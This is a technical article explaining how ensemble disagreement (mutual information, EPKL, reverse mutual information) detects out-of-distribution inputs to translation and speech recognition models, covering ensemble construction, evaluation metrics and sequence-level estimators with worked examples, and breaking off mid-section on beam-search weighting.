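# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs to translation and speech recognition models by ensemble disagreement

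## What the detector does and the terms it needs

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising, while a machine-learning model is in use, inputs that differ too much from its training data for its output to be reliable. For example, a model built to translate English into German may return a French sentence unchanged and assign that output a high probability. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, observed this when they gave French news sentences to English-to-German models, and they call the effect pathological. A program that relies on the model's probability would accept the French as a good translation.

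Ensemble disagreement is one way to detect out-of-distribution inputs. An engineer trains an ensemble, which is a group of models for the same task, and runs each model, called a member, on every input. The disagreement score is a number that measures how far the members' predictions differ. If the score is high, the system can pass the input to a person or decline to answer.

### How the model writes its output

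Translation models and many speech recognisers are sequence-to-sequence models: they map one sequence, such as English words or a stretch of audio, to another. They produce the output one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns those scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The probabilities depend on the input and on the tokens already written. Multiplying them along the output gives the probability of the whole sequence:

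$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x)$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ is an output of $L$ tokens, and $y_{<l}$ is the tokens before position $l$. If a model translating "The house is small" into German gives "Das" a probability of 0.9, then "Haus" 0.8, "ist" 0.95, "klein" 0.7 and the end of the sentence 0.98, the probability of the whole German sentence is the product of these, about 0.47.

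Finding the most probable output is harder than scoring a given one. Malinin and Gales's translation models have a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁶ possible outputs of ten tokens, too many for any computer to score. Most systems therefore use beam search, which extends a few partial outputs (hypotheses) by one token at each step and keeps only the most probable results. For example, suppose the first step gives "Das" a probability of 0.6 and "Dieses" 0.4. If the best continuation of "Das" has probability 0.5 and the best continuation of "Dieses" has 0.9, the hypothesis starting with "Dieses" becomes the more probable, at 0.36 against 0.30. A search that kept only one hypothesis would have dropped "Dieses" after the first step. Malinin and Gales kept 5 hypotheses for translation and 20 for speech. Beam search can still miss the most probable output, but it finds good ones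 with a manageable amount of computation.

This procedure always produces an output. The softmax assigns probabilities that sum to 1 for any input, so some token always ranks first, and beam search always returns a highest-scoring hypothesis. The vocabulary has no token for "this is not English" unless the builders add one.

The size of the probability is also a poor warning that an input is out of distribution. The softmax uses the exponential function, so a modest lead in the raw scores becomes a large lead in probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, which gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91%. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, sketch a case in which the line fitted to the training data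 continues past the last data point, and a point far outside the data is assigned its class with probability 1. The problem can be worse for sequences because, as Lang, Zheng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP*, every token depends on the ones before it, so an early error can propagate through the rest of the output.

### Which inputs count as out-of-distribution

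An in-distribution input resembles the training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input differs from it in domain, language, structure or recording conditions. Malinin and Gales trained their English-to-German models on policy documents, news and web pages. For these models, a medical summary is OOD because of its domain, and a French sentence is OOD because of its language. An English news sentence with its tokens in random order is OOD because of its structure, although each token is familiar.

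Their speech recognisers learned from 960 hours of people reading story books aloud in English. For these models the OOD test inputs were noisier recordings from the same collection, recordings of meetings, and French speech. The noisy recordings are a borderline case because they are still English story books read aloud, only harder to transcribe. The tester chooses whether to count them as OOD, and a detector's figures depend on such choices.

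For text classification, Lang and colleagues define an OOD input as one whose correct label is missing from the labels the classifier learned, such as a customer's request that matches none of the requests a dialogue system supports. This definition does not carry over to translation, because a translation model has no list of labels. For tasks that turn text into text, their survey more loosely defines an OOD input as one that deviates significantly from the training data. Nobody has set a numerical threshold for "significantly".

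Detecting an unfamiliar input is different from detecting a wrong output. A translation model can mistranslate an ordinary news sentence because of one idiom, and it can translate a medical sentence correctly even though it was not trained on any medical text. An OOD detector will therefore flag some inputs that the model translates well. Hendrycks and Gimpel treat error detection and OOD detection as two tasks with separate tests.

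### Three kinds of uncertainty, and the bet on disagreement

Total uncertainty is all the doubt in a prediction, whatever the cause. For example, a traveller waiting for a bus in a strange town has little idea when it will come, because she has no timetable and traffic is heavy. Her total uncertainty includes the doubt from both causes without separating them. For an ensemble, total uncertainty is the entropy of the members' averaged prediction. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the possible outputs.

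Data uncertainty comes from the task itself, so more training data does not remove it. For example, the English word "you" can be translated into German as the familiar "du" or the formal "Sie". If the sentence gives no clue, even an excellent model should divide the probability between them. Speech recognition has less data uncertainty because a recording normally has one correct transcription, while a sentence usually has several good translations.

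Knowledge uncertainty comes from a lack of training data. Someone who arrives in a town where the trams run exactly on time does not know when the next one leaves until she reads the timetable, and then she does. A French sentence should produce this kind of uncertainty in a model that learned only from English and German. (Many papers write "aleatoric" for data uncertainty and "epistemic" for knowledge uncertainty.)

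An ensemble's averaged prediction cannot separate data uncertainty from knowledge uncertainty. For example, two members translating "you" into German might each give "du" and "Sie" a probability of 50%. Alternatively, one might give almost all its probability to "du" and the other almost all to "Sie". The average is about fifty-fifty in both cases, so the total uncertainty is about the same. The members disagree only in the second case, and the detector uses that disagreement as its estimate of knowledge uncertainty.

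Several curves drawn through the same set of dots must run close together near the dots but can spread apart farther away. The members of an ensemble start from different random settings and learn from the same data, so by analogy they should agree where the data taught them the answer and differ on unfamiliar inputs. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) tested nearly this setup with five small networks and twenty noisy points from a cubic curve. Combining the networks improved the predictions, most of all far from the points.

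They also trained networks on handwritten digits and then tested them on letters of the alphabet. The networks disagreed more on letters that looked unlike any digit. They agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1, so a detector using disagreement alone would not have flagged it as OOD.

The detector assumes that ensemble members will disagree on out-of-distribution inputs, and this assumption needs testing on each kind of input. Ordinary training makes every member fit the training data, but it doesn't make them disagree on other inputs. Members that share data and design may well make the same mistake. If they all copied the French sentence with the same high probability, the disagreement score would stay low.

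### How to read the test results

Researchers test a detector by scoring some inputs they count as in-distribution and some they count as OOD, then checking how well the scores separate the two groups. Suppose a higher score means more disagreement. The in-distribution inputs score 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, and the OOD inputs score 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution input. Five inputs of each kind make 25 pairs. The OOD input with score 4 ranks above three in-distribution inputs, those with scores 6 and 7 rank above four each, and those with scores 9 and 10 rank above all five. The OOD input therefore has the higher score in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 84%. A perfect detector reaches 100%, and random scores give 50%. Hendrycks and Gimpel offer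 a rough scale on which 90% and above is excellent and 50% to 60% is a failure, though they call it debatable.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a probability can be misleading as a number and still rank inputs usefully. The digit classifier that gave noise a probability of 91% tended to give real digits a higher one, and using that probability as the score gave an AUROC of 90% for telling noise from digits. An AUROC below 50% means that OOD inputs tend to look more normal than the normal ones. This can happen to a detector that relies on total uncertainty when the model confidently copies its input.

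A working system also needs a threshold, and FPR95 describes the detector at one particular threshold. Here, FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector still accepts when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better. With only five in-distribution inputs, reaching 95% means accepting all five, so the threshold has to accept every score up to 8. The detector then also accepts the OOD inputs with scores 4, 6 and 7. That is three out of five, so the FPR95 is 60%, even though the same scores gave an AUROC of 84%. The FPR95 is high mostly because one in-distribution input scored 8. If that input had scored 5.5, the AUROC would have been 92% and the FPR95 20%.

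Papers differ on which class they call positive, so "false positive rate" can mean two different things. In the definition above, in-distribution inputs are positive, and a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepts as in-distribution. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, use this convention, as do Lang and colleagues. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, treat OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the OOD inputs. On the ten scores above, catching all five OOD inputs means flagging every score from 4 upwards, including the in-distribution inputs with scores 5 and 8. FPR95 is then 40%, compared with 60% under the first convention.

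Both figures come from the same detector, so anyone comparing FPR95 across papers has to check how each paper defines it. AUROC doesn't have this problem, because swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the scores leaves it unchanged.

### Where the method comes from

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" in 2016. Their baseline used the highest softmax probability as its score, and they tested it on images, text and speech. At a conference that year, Gal and Ghahramani presented Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random units of a single network while it runs, so that repeated passes give different answers, much as separate models would. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used separately trained networks in their deep ensembles, formally published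 in 2017. The ensembles' uncertainty rose faster on unseen classes than that of Monte Carlo dropout, which stayed overconfident on some of them. Work on sequences followed between 2019 and 2021. In *Wat zei je?*, Xiao, Gomez and Gal (2020) applied dropout to a German-to-English translator and used its uncertainty to detect Dutch sentences, which share many word forms with German. Malinin and Gales used ensembles of separately trained models, ten for each translation task and six for speech recognition, where to their knowledge nobody had yet studied uncertainty in models that produce output token by token.

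## Building the ensemble

An ensemble can detect unfamiliar inputs only if its members differ. Copies of one trained model would need no extra training, but they would agree on every input. The methods below vary in how much training they need and how much their members differ. They save little computation at run time, because the system must run every member on every input unless the builder distils the ensemble into a single model.

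### Separate training runs

The simplest method is to train the same model several times on the same data with different random seeds. The seed sets the initial weights (the network's adjustable numbers) and the order of the training examples. Training lowers the loss, a measure of the model's errors on the training data, and many different settings of the weights reach a similarly low loss. Researchers picture these settings as lying in separate valleys, or basins, and runs that start from different weights tend to end in different basins. The resulting models fit the training data about equally well but may respond differently to other inputs.

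Malinin and Gales built all their ensembles from separately trained models, because earlier comparisons had found that such ensembles beat other kinds even with far fewer members. They left the alternatives to future work. For translation they used Transformer-big, the larger of two standard sizes of the Transformer, the network design behind most current translation systems. They trained ten models on 4.5 million English-German sentence pairs and another ten on 40.8 million English-French pairs. Each English-German model trained for 193,000 steps, or about 49 passes through the data, and each English-French model trained for 800,000 steps, or about 19 passes.

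For speech, Malinin and Gales trained six VGG-Transformers, which process the audio with convolutional layers, a design borrowed from image recognition, before passing it to a Transformer. Each model made 80 passes through the 960 hours of recordings. Within each run, they averaged the weights saved over the last ten passes for translation and the last thirty for speech. This averaging produces one better model per run, so it adds no members to the ensemble.

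Speech training took 8 days on 8 Nvidia V100 GPUs, or 64 GPU-days. Malinin and Gales do not state whether this covers one recogniser or all six. If it covers only one, the ensemble took 384 GPU-days in total; otherwise, each recogniser took about 11. They give no training time for the translators, but the ten English-to-German models needed 1.93 million training steps in total, ten times as many as a single model.

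Their word error rates give a first idea of how far such members differ. This measure counts wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words in the correct transcript. For a single recogniser, it was 5.6% ± 0.2 points on clean recordings of story books and 78.7% ± 13.4 points on recordings of meetings, which were OOD for these models. The error rate therefore varied much more between recognisers on the unfamiliar audio.

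The translation models differed much less. Their BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100, had a spread of 0.2 points on news and 0.5 on medical text. Two models with the same average score can still translate individual sentences differently, so these figures are only a rough guide to disagreement.

### Members from a single run

Monte Carlo dropout requires training and storing only one model. At inference, it switches off a different random set of units on each pass through the network. Each pass acts as one ensemble member, so ten members still require ten passes per input.

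Ensemble members made with dropout share all their weights and differ only in which units are off. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) cites evidence that separately trained networks give better uncertainty estimates, but notes that training them one after another is slow and running them together uses a lot of memory. *Uncertainty-Aware Machine Translation Evaluation* (2021) compared the two methods on a related task, predicting the quality of a translation. The separately trained models were somewhat more accurate and gave narrower confidence intervals, but had no significant advantage on the other measures. Given the extra training they required, the study favored dropout. This result may not carry over to models that generate translations token by token, since the study tested a model that only scores them.

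Engineers can also get several members from one training run by saving snapshots of the model. They lower the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, until the model settles, and save a copy. They then raise the rate to move the weights away and repeat the cycle. *Generalized Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks* (2023) explains that this works because the weights can pass through several low points of the loss in a single run.

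In *Logit-Based Ensemble Distribution Distillation for Robust Autoregressive Sequence Uncertainties*, Fathullah, Xia and Gales (2023) compared snapshots with separate runs on translation. They trained English-to-German models of the smaller standard size and used news as the in-distribution test set. The table gives training time relative to a single model, BLEU on news, and AUROC for detecting three kinds of OOD text from the members' disagreement.

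| Model | Training time | BLEU | Medical text | Reddit comments | Specialised Wikipedia articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 1.0 | 25.85 | – | – | – |
| Five separate runs | 5.0 | 26.72 | 61.9% | 63.7% | 44.0% |
| Five snapshots | 1.5 | 26.54 | 62.6% | 63.1% | 47.4% |

The snapshots detected OOD text about as well as the separate models with less than a third of the training. The same held for larger English-to-Russian models, where the two AUROCs differed by less than two points on every test set. However, neither ensemble detected these texts well, and both did worse than chance on the Wikipedia articles. Their similar scores therefore don't show that they would be equally good on inputs that are easier to detect, such as sentences with their words shuffled. Using snapshots reduces only the training, since both ensembles have 304.5 million parameters, compared with 60.9 million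 for one model.

### Several copies of one pretrained model

Most builders now start from a large model that someone else has trained, and almost none of them can train such a model five times from scratch. Even five fine-tuned copies take a lot of storage. An 8-billion-parameter model at two bytes per parameter takes 16 gigabytes, so five copies take 80.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this cost. It freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small correction, called an adapter, for some of the model's weight matrices. *Uncertainty-Aware Adaptation of Large Language Models for Protein-Protein Interaction Analysis* (2025) writes member $m$ of a LoRA ensemble as

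$$W_m = W_0 + B_m A_m$$

where $W_0$ is a frozen matrix that all members share, and $B_m$ and $A_m$ are two thin matrices that belong to one member. If $W_0$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, $B_m$ has 8 columns and $A_m$ has 8 rows, and together they hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. The system keeps one copy of the large model in memory and switches adapters to run each member.

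A common choice is to train five adapters that differ only in their seed. *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) trains five rank-8 adapters per base model for one pass through the data, and estimates knowledge uncertainty from how much their answers differ in meaning. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) uses Monte Carlo dropout and an ensemble of separately tuned LoRA models as baselines for a newer method.

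Changing the seed makes less difference in LoRA fine-tuning than in training from scratch. LoRA usually starts one of its two thin matrices at zero, so every member begins as exactly the pretrained model and then moves only a short distance from it. In *Uncertainty-Aware Decoding with Minimum Bayes Risk*, Daheim, Meister and colleagues (2025) tested how much separate runs add in both settings. As an alternative that takes less compute, they used a training method that learns a mean and a variance for every weight in a single run. They compared four members drawn from one such run with four members from separate runs.

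Ensembling small Transformers trained from scratch to translate German into English improved BLEU only when the members came from separate training runs. A single model scored 36.1 with beam search, four members from one run scored 35.8, and four from separate runs scored 38.3. When Gemma-2B, a pretrained language model from Google, was fine-tuned with LoRA to translate English into German, members from one run gave most of the gain. The single model scored 19.7, four members from one run scored 20.9, and four from separate runs scored 21.2.

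Daheim and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. Fine-tuned models may all end up in the same loss basin, so that separate runs add little variety. It may also be easier to learn a good distribution over the few weights of an adapter than over a whole network. They also measured how much the members' translations differed by computing BLEU between members, and found that ensembles with more varied translations produced better output. These experiments don't test OOD detection, but if separate LoRA runs do end up close together, they may disagree little on inputs that models trained from scratch would have disagreed about.

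Some builders therefore make the adapters differ on purpose. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) trains five adapters that modify different parts of the network, with ranks from 4 to 16 and learning rates that vary fivefold. Each adapter also trains on its own bootstrap sample, drawn at random with replacement from the training set. A sample as large as the original set leaves out about 37% of the examples on average. An adapter with poor settings may disagree with the others on ordinary inputs too, which would make the score less useful. *Soft Specialists* (2026) trains the adapters together so that they influence one another.

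Ensemble members with different adapters still share a pretrained model and any mistakes it brings. In *Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models*, Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues (2023) built ensembles on mBART, a pretrained multilingual model. For their English-to-German system, most ensemble scores did worse than chance at detecting French inputs.

Combining unrelated pretrained models partly avoids this problem, although models from different companies still learn from much of the same web text. Daheim and colleagues prompted models from different developers, including Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B, to translate without fine-tuning. Single models averaged 24.6 BLEU, while two models together scored 26.7 and three scored 29.1. Some of the gain may come from including a stronger model.

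### Two ways to average the members

The system usually returns one output from the whole ensemble, so it has to merge the members' probabilities. It can do this token by token or over whole sequences. Token-level averaging, which Malinin and Gales call a product of expectations, averages the $M$ members' probabilities at each position and then multiplies the averages:

$$P_{\text{PE}}(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x, \theta_m)$$

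Here $\theta_m$ stands for the weights of member $m$. Sequence-level averaging, or an expectation of products, lets each member compute the probability of the whole output and averages those:

$$P_{\text{EP}}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x, \theta_m)$$

Suppose two members score the same two-token output. The first gives each token a probability of 0.9, and the second gives each 0.1. Averaging token by token gives 0.5 at both positions, so the output's probability is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Averaging over whole sequences gives 0.41, the mean of the first member's 0.81 and the second's 0.01. The results differ because sequence-level averaging gives more weight to members that assigned higher probability to the earlier tokens. At the second token, the first member has nine times the weight of the second member. When the members agree, the two methods give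 nearly the same answer.

Only sequence-level averaging matches the theory, in which a single model generates the whole output, but token-level averaging did slightly better in Malinin and Gales's tests with beam search.

| Model | English-German BLEU | English-French BLEU | Word error rate, clean speech | Word error rate, noisier speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 28.8 | 45.4 | 5.6% | 14.7% |
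| Token-level ensemble | 30.1 | 46.5 | 4.2% | 11.3% |
| Sequence-level ensemble | 29.9 | 46.3 | 4.5% | 12.6% |

The clean speech is LibriSpeech test-clean, the standard test set for read English. Both ensembles clearly outperform a single model. The gap between them is larger for speech than for translation, where it is only 0.2 BLEU, no more than the spread among single models. Token-level averaging also did better on meetings and on medical text translated into German, but did 0.1 BLEU worse on medical text translated into French.

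Malinin and Gales suspect that beam search is the reason, since it chooses one token at a time and so benefits from a good average at each token. Later results from Daheim and colleagues fit this. They merged whole outputs by picking the candidate most similar to all the others. On the German-to-English task with beam search, token-level averaging scored slightly higher than merging whole outputs, at 38.6 BLEU against 38.3. When the models instead sampled each token according to its probability, merging whole outputs scored higher, at 36.0 against 34.6.

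The choice of average also affects detection. A system can generate its output with one kind of average and compute its disagreement score with the other, so Malinin and Gales tried both. Most scores hardly changed, but mutual information, which measures how far the members' predictions are from their average, detected shuffled English sentences with an AUROC of 96.7% under token-level averaging and 72.1% under sequence-level averaging. Malinin and Gales could not explain why token-level averaging was more robust.

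Combining predictions token by token requires all members to share a vocabulary and expose their token probabilities. They also have to run in step, which is difficult if they don't fit on one GPU. Merging finished outputs at the sequence level lets each member run separately, and it is the only option for models whose interface returns only text.

### How many members

Malinin and Gales also measured accuracy with smaller ensembles and found that each extra member helped less than the one before. Four to six translators, or two to three recognisers, gave most of the improvement of the full ensembles with about half the computation. Daheim and colleagues tried up to 32 members and found that adding separately trained models generally improved translation. Drawing more members from a single training run did not help when they used beam search.

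These results concern output quality, and detection may need a different number of models, because better translation doesn't always come with better detection. In the snapshot comparison on English to Russian, five separate runs raised BLEU by 0.53 over a single model and five snapshots raised it by only 0.14, but the snapshots detected OOD text just as well.

Direct evidence on how ensemble size affects detection comes mainly from image models. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell found that uncertainty on unseen classes rose as they added networks to their ensembles. For sequence models, Malinin and Gales tested detection with ensembles of ten translation models and of six speech recognition models, and Fathullah and colleagues tested it with five translation models. The two studies used different models and test sets, so comparing their results does not isolate the effect of ensemble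 size.

Extra members should help more if the members fail independently. Suppose each translator has a 70% chance of copying a given French sentence, and the detector misses the sentence only if all of them copy it. With independent failures, three members all copy it 34% of the time, five 17% and ten 3%. Going from five to ten would then be well worth the extra computation, even if BLEU had stopped improving. If the members copy for a shared reason, such as untranslated sentences in their common training data, they will tend to copy the same sentences, and the tenth member will add little.

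## Computing the disagreement score

When an ensemble translates a sentence, every member assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary at each position of the output. The detector has to reduce these probabilities to one disagreement score per input. The score can be calculated exactly with little compute for a single token, but this is impossible for a whole sentence, so the detector has to estimate it.

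### Disagreement about one token

Let $p_m(k)$ be the probability that member $m$ gives to token $k$, and let $\bar p(k)$ be the plain average over the $M$ members. All the main scores come from three quantities:

$$D = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\sum_k p_m(k)\ln p_m(k)$$

$$H = -\sum_k \bar p(k)\ln \bar p(k)$$

$$C = -\sum_k \bar p(k)\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\ln p_m(k)$$

$D$ is the average of the members' entropies, and it estimates data uncertainty. $H$ is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which is the total uncertainty. $C$ is the average cross-entropy over all ordered pairs of members, including each member paired with itself. For each pair, the cross-entropy is the expected negative log-probability that the second member gives to a token sampled from the first. $C$ is large when members give low probability to one another's tokens.

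$D$ is never larger than $H$, and $H$ is never larger than $C$. Each disagreement score is the gap between two of these quantities:

$$\text{mutual information} = H - D = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathrm{KL}(p_m \,\|\, \bar p)$$

$$\text{EPKL} = C - D = \frac{1}{M^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \mathrm{KL}(p_i \,\|\, p_j)$$

$$\text{RMI} = C - H = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mathrm{KL}(\bar p \,\|\, p_m)$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p(k)\ln\frac{p(k)}{q(k)}$. It measures how much worse $q$ predicts tokens drawn from $p$ than $p$ does. It is zero when the two are identical, and swapping $p$ and $q$ usually changes its value. Mutual information is the average divergence of each member from the ensemble average. Reverse mutual information (RMI), which Malinin and Gales introduced, swaps the two distributions in each divergence. Expected pairwise KL divergence (EPKL) is the average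 divergence between pairs of members.

RMI equals EPKL minus mutual information, because $(C-D)-(H-D)=C-H$. Of the three measures, only mutual information adds to data uncertainty to give total uncertainty, since $H = D + (H-D)$. Adding EPKL to data uncertainty gives $C$, which is larger than the total uncertainty whenever the members disagree. Subtracting RMI from total uncertainty does not give data uncertainty either.

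In *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024) distinguish the scores by which model makes the prediction and which is treated as the unknown true model. With mutual information, each member predicts and the ensemble average is treated as the true model. With RMI, the average predicts and each member in turn is treated as the true model. With EPKL, one member predicts and another is treated as the true model.

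### An example with two members and three tokens

Suppose two members have to choose between "du", "Sie" and one other token. The table uses natural logarithms.

| Case | Member 1 | Member 2 | Total uncertainty | Mutual information | EPKL | RMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | (0.495, 0.495, 0.01) | (0.495, 0.495, 0.01) | 0.742 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (b) | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) | 0.742 | 0.630 | 2.224 | 1.593 |
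| (c) | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | 0.112 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Cases (a) and (b) are the two earlier ways of splitting the probability between "du" and "Sie", so they have the same average prediction and the same total uncertainty. The models disagree only in (b), where $D = 0.112$, $H = 0.742$ and $C = 2.336$. Mutual information is $H - D$, RMI is $C - H$, and EPKL is their sum, $C - D$.

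In (c) both members are nearly certain of "du", and every score is low. The probabilities would be the same if "du" were wrong, so no formula applied to them could detect the error.

Mutual information levels off as the members' predictions become more extreme, while RMI and EPKL keep growing. If the members in (b) lowered their 0.01s to 0.0001 and raised their 0.98s to 0.9998, mutual information would rise only from 0.630 to 0.692, but RMI would rise from 1.593 to 3.912 and EPKL from 2.224 to 4.604. Mutual information cannot exceed $\ln M$, which is 0.693 for two members and 2.303 for ten. RMI and EPKL have no upper limit, and both become infinite if one member gives zero probability to a token to which another gives a nonzero probability. This makes RMI more sensitive than mutual information to strong disagreement, but also to a single faulty member. Software should use log-probabilities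 throughout, because rounding can otherwise turn a very small probability into zero.

The EPKL of 2.224 is an average over all four ordered pairs, including each member paired with itself. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) leaves out the self-pairs and divides by $M(M-1)$, which would give 4.447 here. With ten members, leaving them out raises EPKL by only 11%. The choice of definition never changes how a given ensemble ranks inputs, so AUROC stays the same. However, a threshold set under one definition does not carry over to the other, and without the self-pairs, RMI no longer equals EPKL minus mutual information.

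*Variance-Gated Ensembles* also objects that EPKL takes too much computation for large ensembles and vocabularies, since the number of pairs grows with the square of the ensemble size. However, a program can avoid looping over the pairs by computing $C$ and $D$ in one pass over the members and subtracting. Multiplying the result by $M/(M-1)$ gives the version without self-pairs.

A more basic objection to mutual information is that it uses the ensemble average in place of the true distribution. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, reports the argument that this assumption fails for a finite ensemble. Pairwise scores avoid the assumption. The survey also describes a pairwise score based on the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which, unlike KL, is symmetric and stays between 0 and 1 with base-2 logarithms. For the two members in (b), this divergence equals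 their mutual information converted to bits, 0.909.

A score with a stronger theoretical basis does not always detect OOD inputs better. Schweighofer and colleagues tested ensembles of image classifiers on 16 pairings of in-distribution and OOD images. Total uncertainty detected the OOD images better than the disagreement scores did, and a disagreement score was best on only one pairing. But disagreement worked better for images with a moderate amount of added corruption. They suggest that the other scores may have done well because the image datasets contain little noise. If each image has one clear label, high total uncertainty is already a sign that an image may be OOD. In translation, an ordinary sentence can have many good translations, so its total uncertainty can be high even when it is in-distribution.

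### From one token to a whole sentence

At the level of the sentence, the same definitions apply with whole outputs in place of tokens. Total uncertainty becomes

$$\mathcal{H} = -\sum_{y} \bar P(y \mid x)\,\ln \bar P(y \mid x)$$

where $\bar P(y \mid x)$ is the ensemble's probability for the complete output $y$. The sum runs over every possible output, and no computer can score them all. Mutual information, EPKL and RMI involve sums of the same size.

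The way out is that $\mathcal{H}$ is an average. It is the average of $-\ln \bar P(y \mid x)$ over outputs drawn at random according to $\bar P$, so a program can draw a manageable number of outputs $S$ and average over those:

$$\hat{\mathcal{H}}_{\text{joint}} = -\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{1}{L_s}\ln \bar P(y^{(s)} \mid x)$$

Malinin and Gales call this a joint-sequence estimate. The factor $1/L_s$ divides by the number of output tokens, so the result is an uncertainty per token.

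The second kind of estimate uses the chain rule of entropy. The probability of an output is a product over positions, so its logarithm is a sum, and the uncertainty about the sentence is the sum of the uncertainties about each next token. The program still draws outputs, but at every position it computes the exact entropy over the whole vocabulary:

$$\hat{\mathcal{H}}_{\text{chain}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{H_1^{(s)}+H_2^{(s)}+\dots+H_{L_s}^{(s)}}{L_s}$$

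Here $H_l^{(s)}$ is the single-token $H$ at position $l$, after the earlier tokens of output $s$.

Suppose the ensemble gives "Das Haus ist klein" the same probabilities as the single model in the earlier example, about 0.47 for all five tokens together (including the end marker) and 0.7 for "klein". The joint-sequence estimate from this one output is $-\ln(0.47)/5$, or about 0.15, regardless of how the other 0.3 of the probability at "klein" is distributed. The chain-rule estimate depends on that distribution, since the entropy at that position is 0.61 if all of the 0.3 goes to "winzig" (tiny) and 2.68 if it is spread evenly over a thousand tokens.

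The chain-rule estimate is usually steadier than the joint-sequence estimate when there are few samples, because it uses the whole distribution. The joint-sequence estimate depends more on which outputs the program happened to draw. Both approach the true total uncertainty as the number of samples grows.

### Why RMI is easier to estimate

The estimates of disagreement differ in which model has to supply the samples. RMI averages over outputs of the ensemble, so samples from the ensemble's averaged prediction are the right ones:

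$$\hat{\mathcal{M}}_{\text{joint}} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\frac{1}{L_s}\left[\ln \bar P(y^{(s)}\mid x) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\ln P(y^{(s)}\mid x,\theta_m)\right]$$

The bracket is the log of the ensemble's probability minus the average of the members' log-probabilities. In case (b), if the program draws "du", the bracket is $\ln 0.495 - \frac{1}{2}(\ln 0.98 + \ln 0.01)$, or 1.609. It is also 1.609 for "Sie", and it is 0 for the third token because both members gave that token a probability of 0.01. The program draws one of the two pronouns 99% of the time, so the average over many draws approaches 0.99 × 1.609 = 1.593, which is the exact RMI.

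The chain-rule version of RMI also converges on the right value. It averages the single-token RMI, $C-H$, along the same outputs.

Mutual information, by contrast, averages over the outputs each member would generate on its own. Estimating it faithfully requires sampling outputs from every member separately and comparing each member's probability for its own output with the ensemble's. EPKL also requires separate samples from every member. The ensemble's ordinary decoding does not produce these samples, so both measures require extra computation.

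Malinin and Gales therefore approximate the two scores by computing the single-token mutual information or EPKL at each position of the ensemble's own outputs. This takes almost no extra computation, but the approximation does not converge to the true value, no matter how many outputs the program samples.

In an extreme example, member 1 always begins with token A and follows any first token with C. Member 2 always begins with B and follows any first token with D. The true mutual information of the two-token output is $\ln 2$, or 0.693, because the first token identifies the member and the second adds no further information. The shortcut with token-level averaging gives 0.693 at each position because it weights both members equally, whatever the first token was. The total is 1.386, twice the maximum possible with two members.

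In practice the shortcut often does little harm. In the translation and speech tests, the AUROC scores of chain-rule mutual information, EPKL and RMI were within a point of each other on most inputs. They differed more on French sentences given to the English-to-German models, where RMI reached 74.8% and mutual information 65.2%.

All these estimates are also limited because every member scores the same output, so from the second token on, each member is continuing text it might not have generated. According to Malinin and Gales, token-level scores depend more on the input near the start of the output and more on the preceding tokens near the end. If the ensemble has already copied half of a French sentence, copying the rest may be the most likely continuation for any member.

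### Using beam search instead of samples

Random sampling from a translation model needs a great many draws before it covers the plausible outputs, and a deployed system runs beam search anyway. It is tempting to reuse the hypotheses in the beam. Each appears there only once, however probable it is, so the program has to weight them:

$$\pi_b = \frac{\bar P(y^{(b)}\mid x)^{1/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} \bar P(y^{(j)}\mid x)^{1/T}}$$

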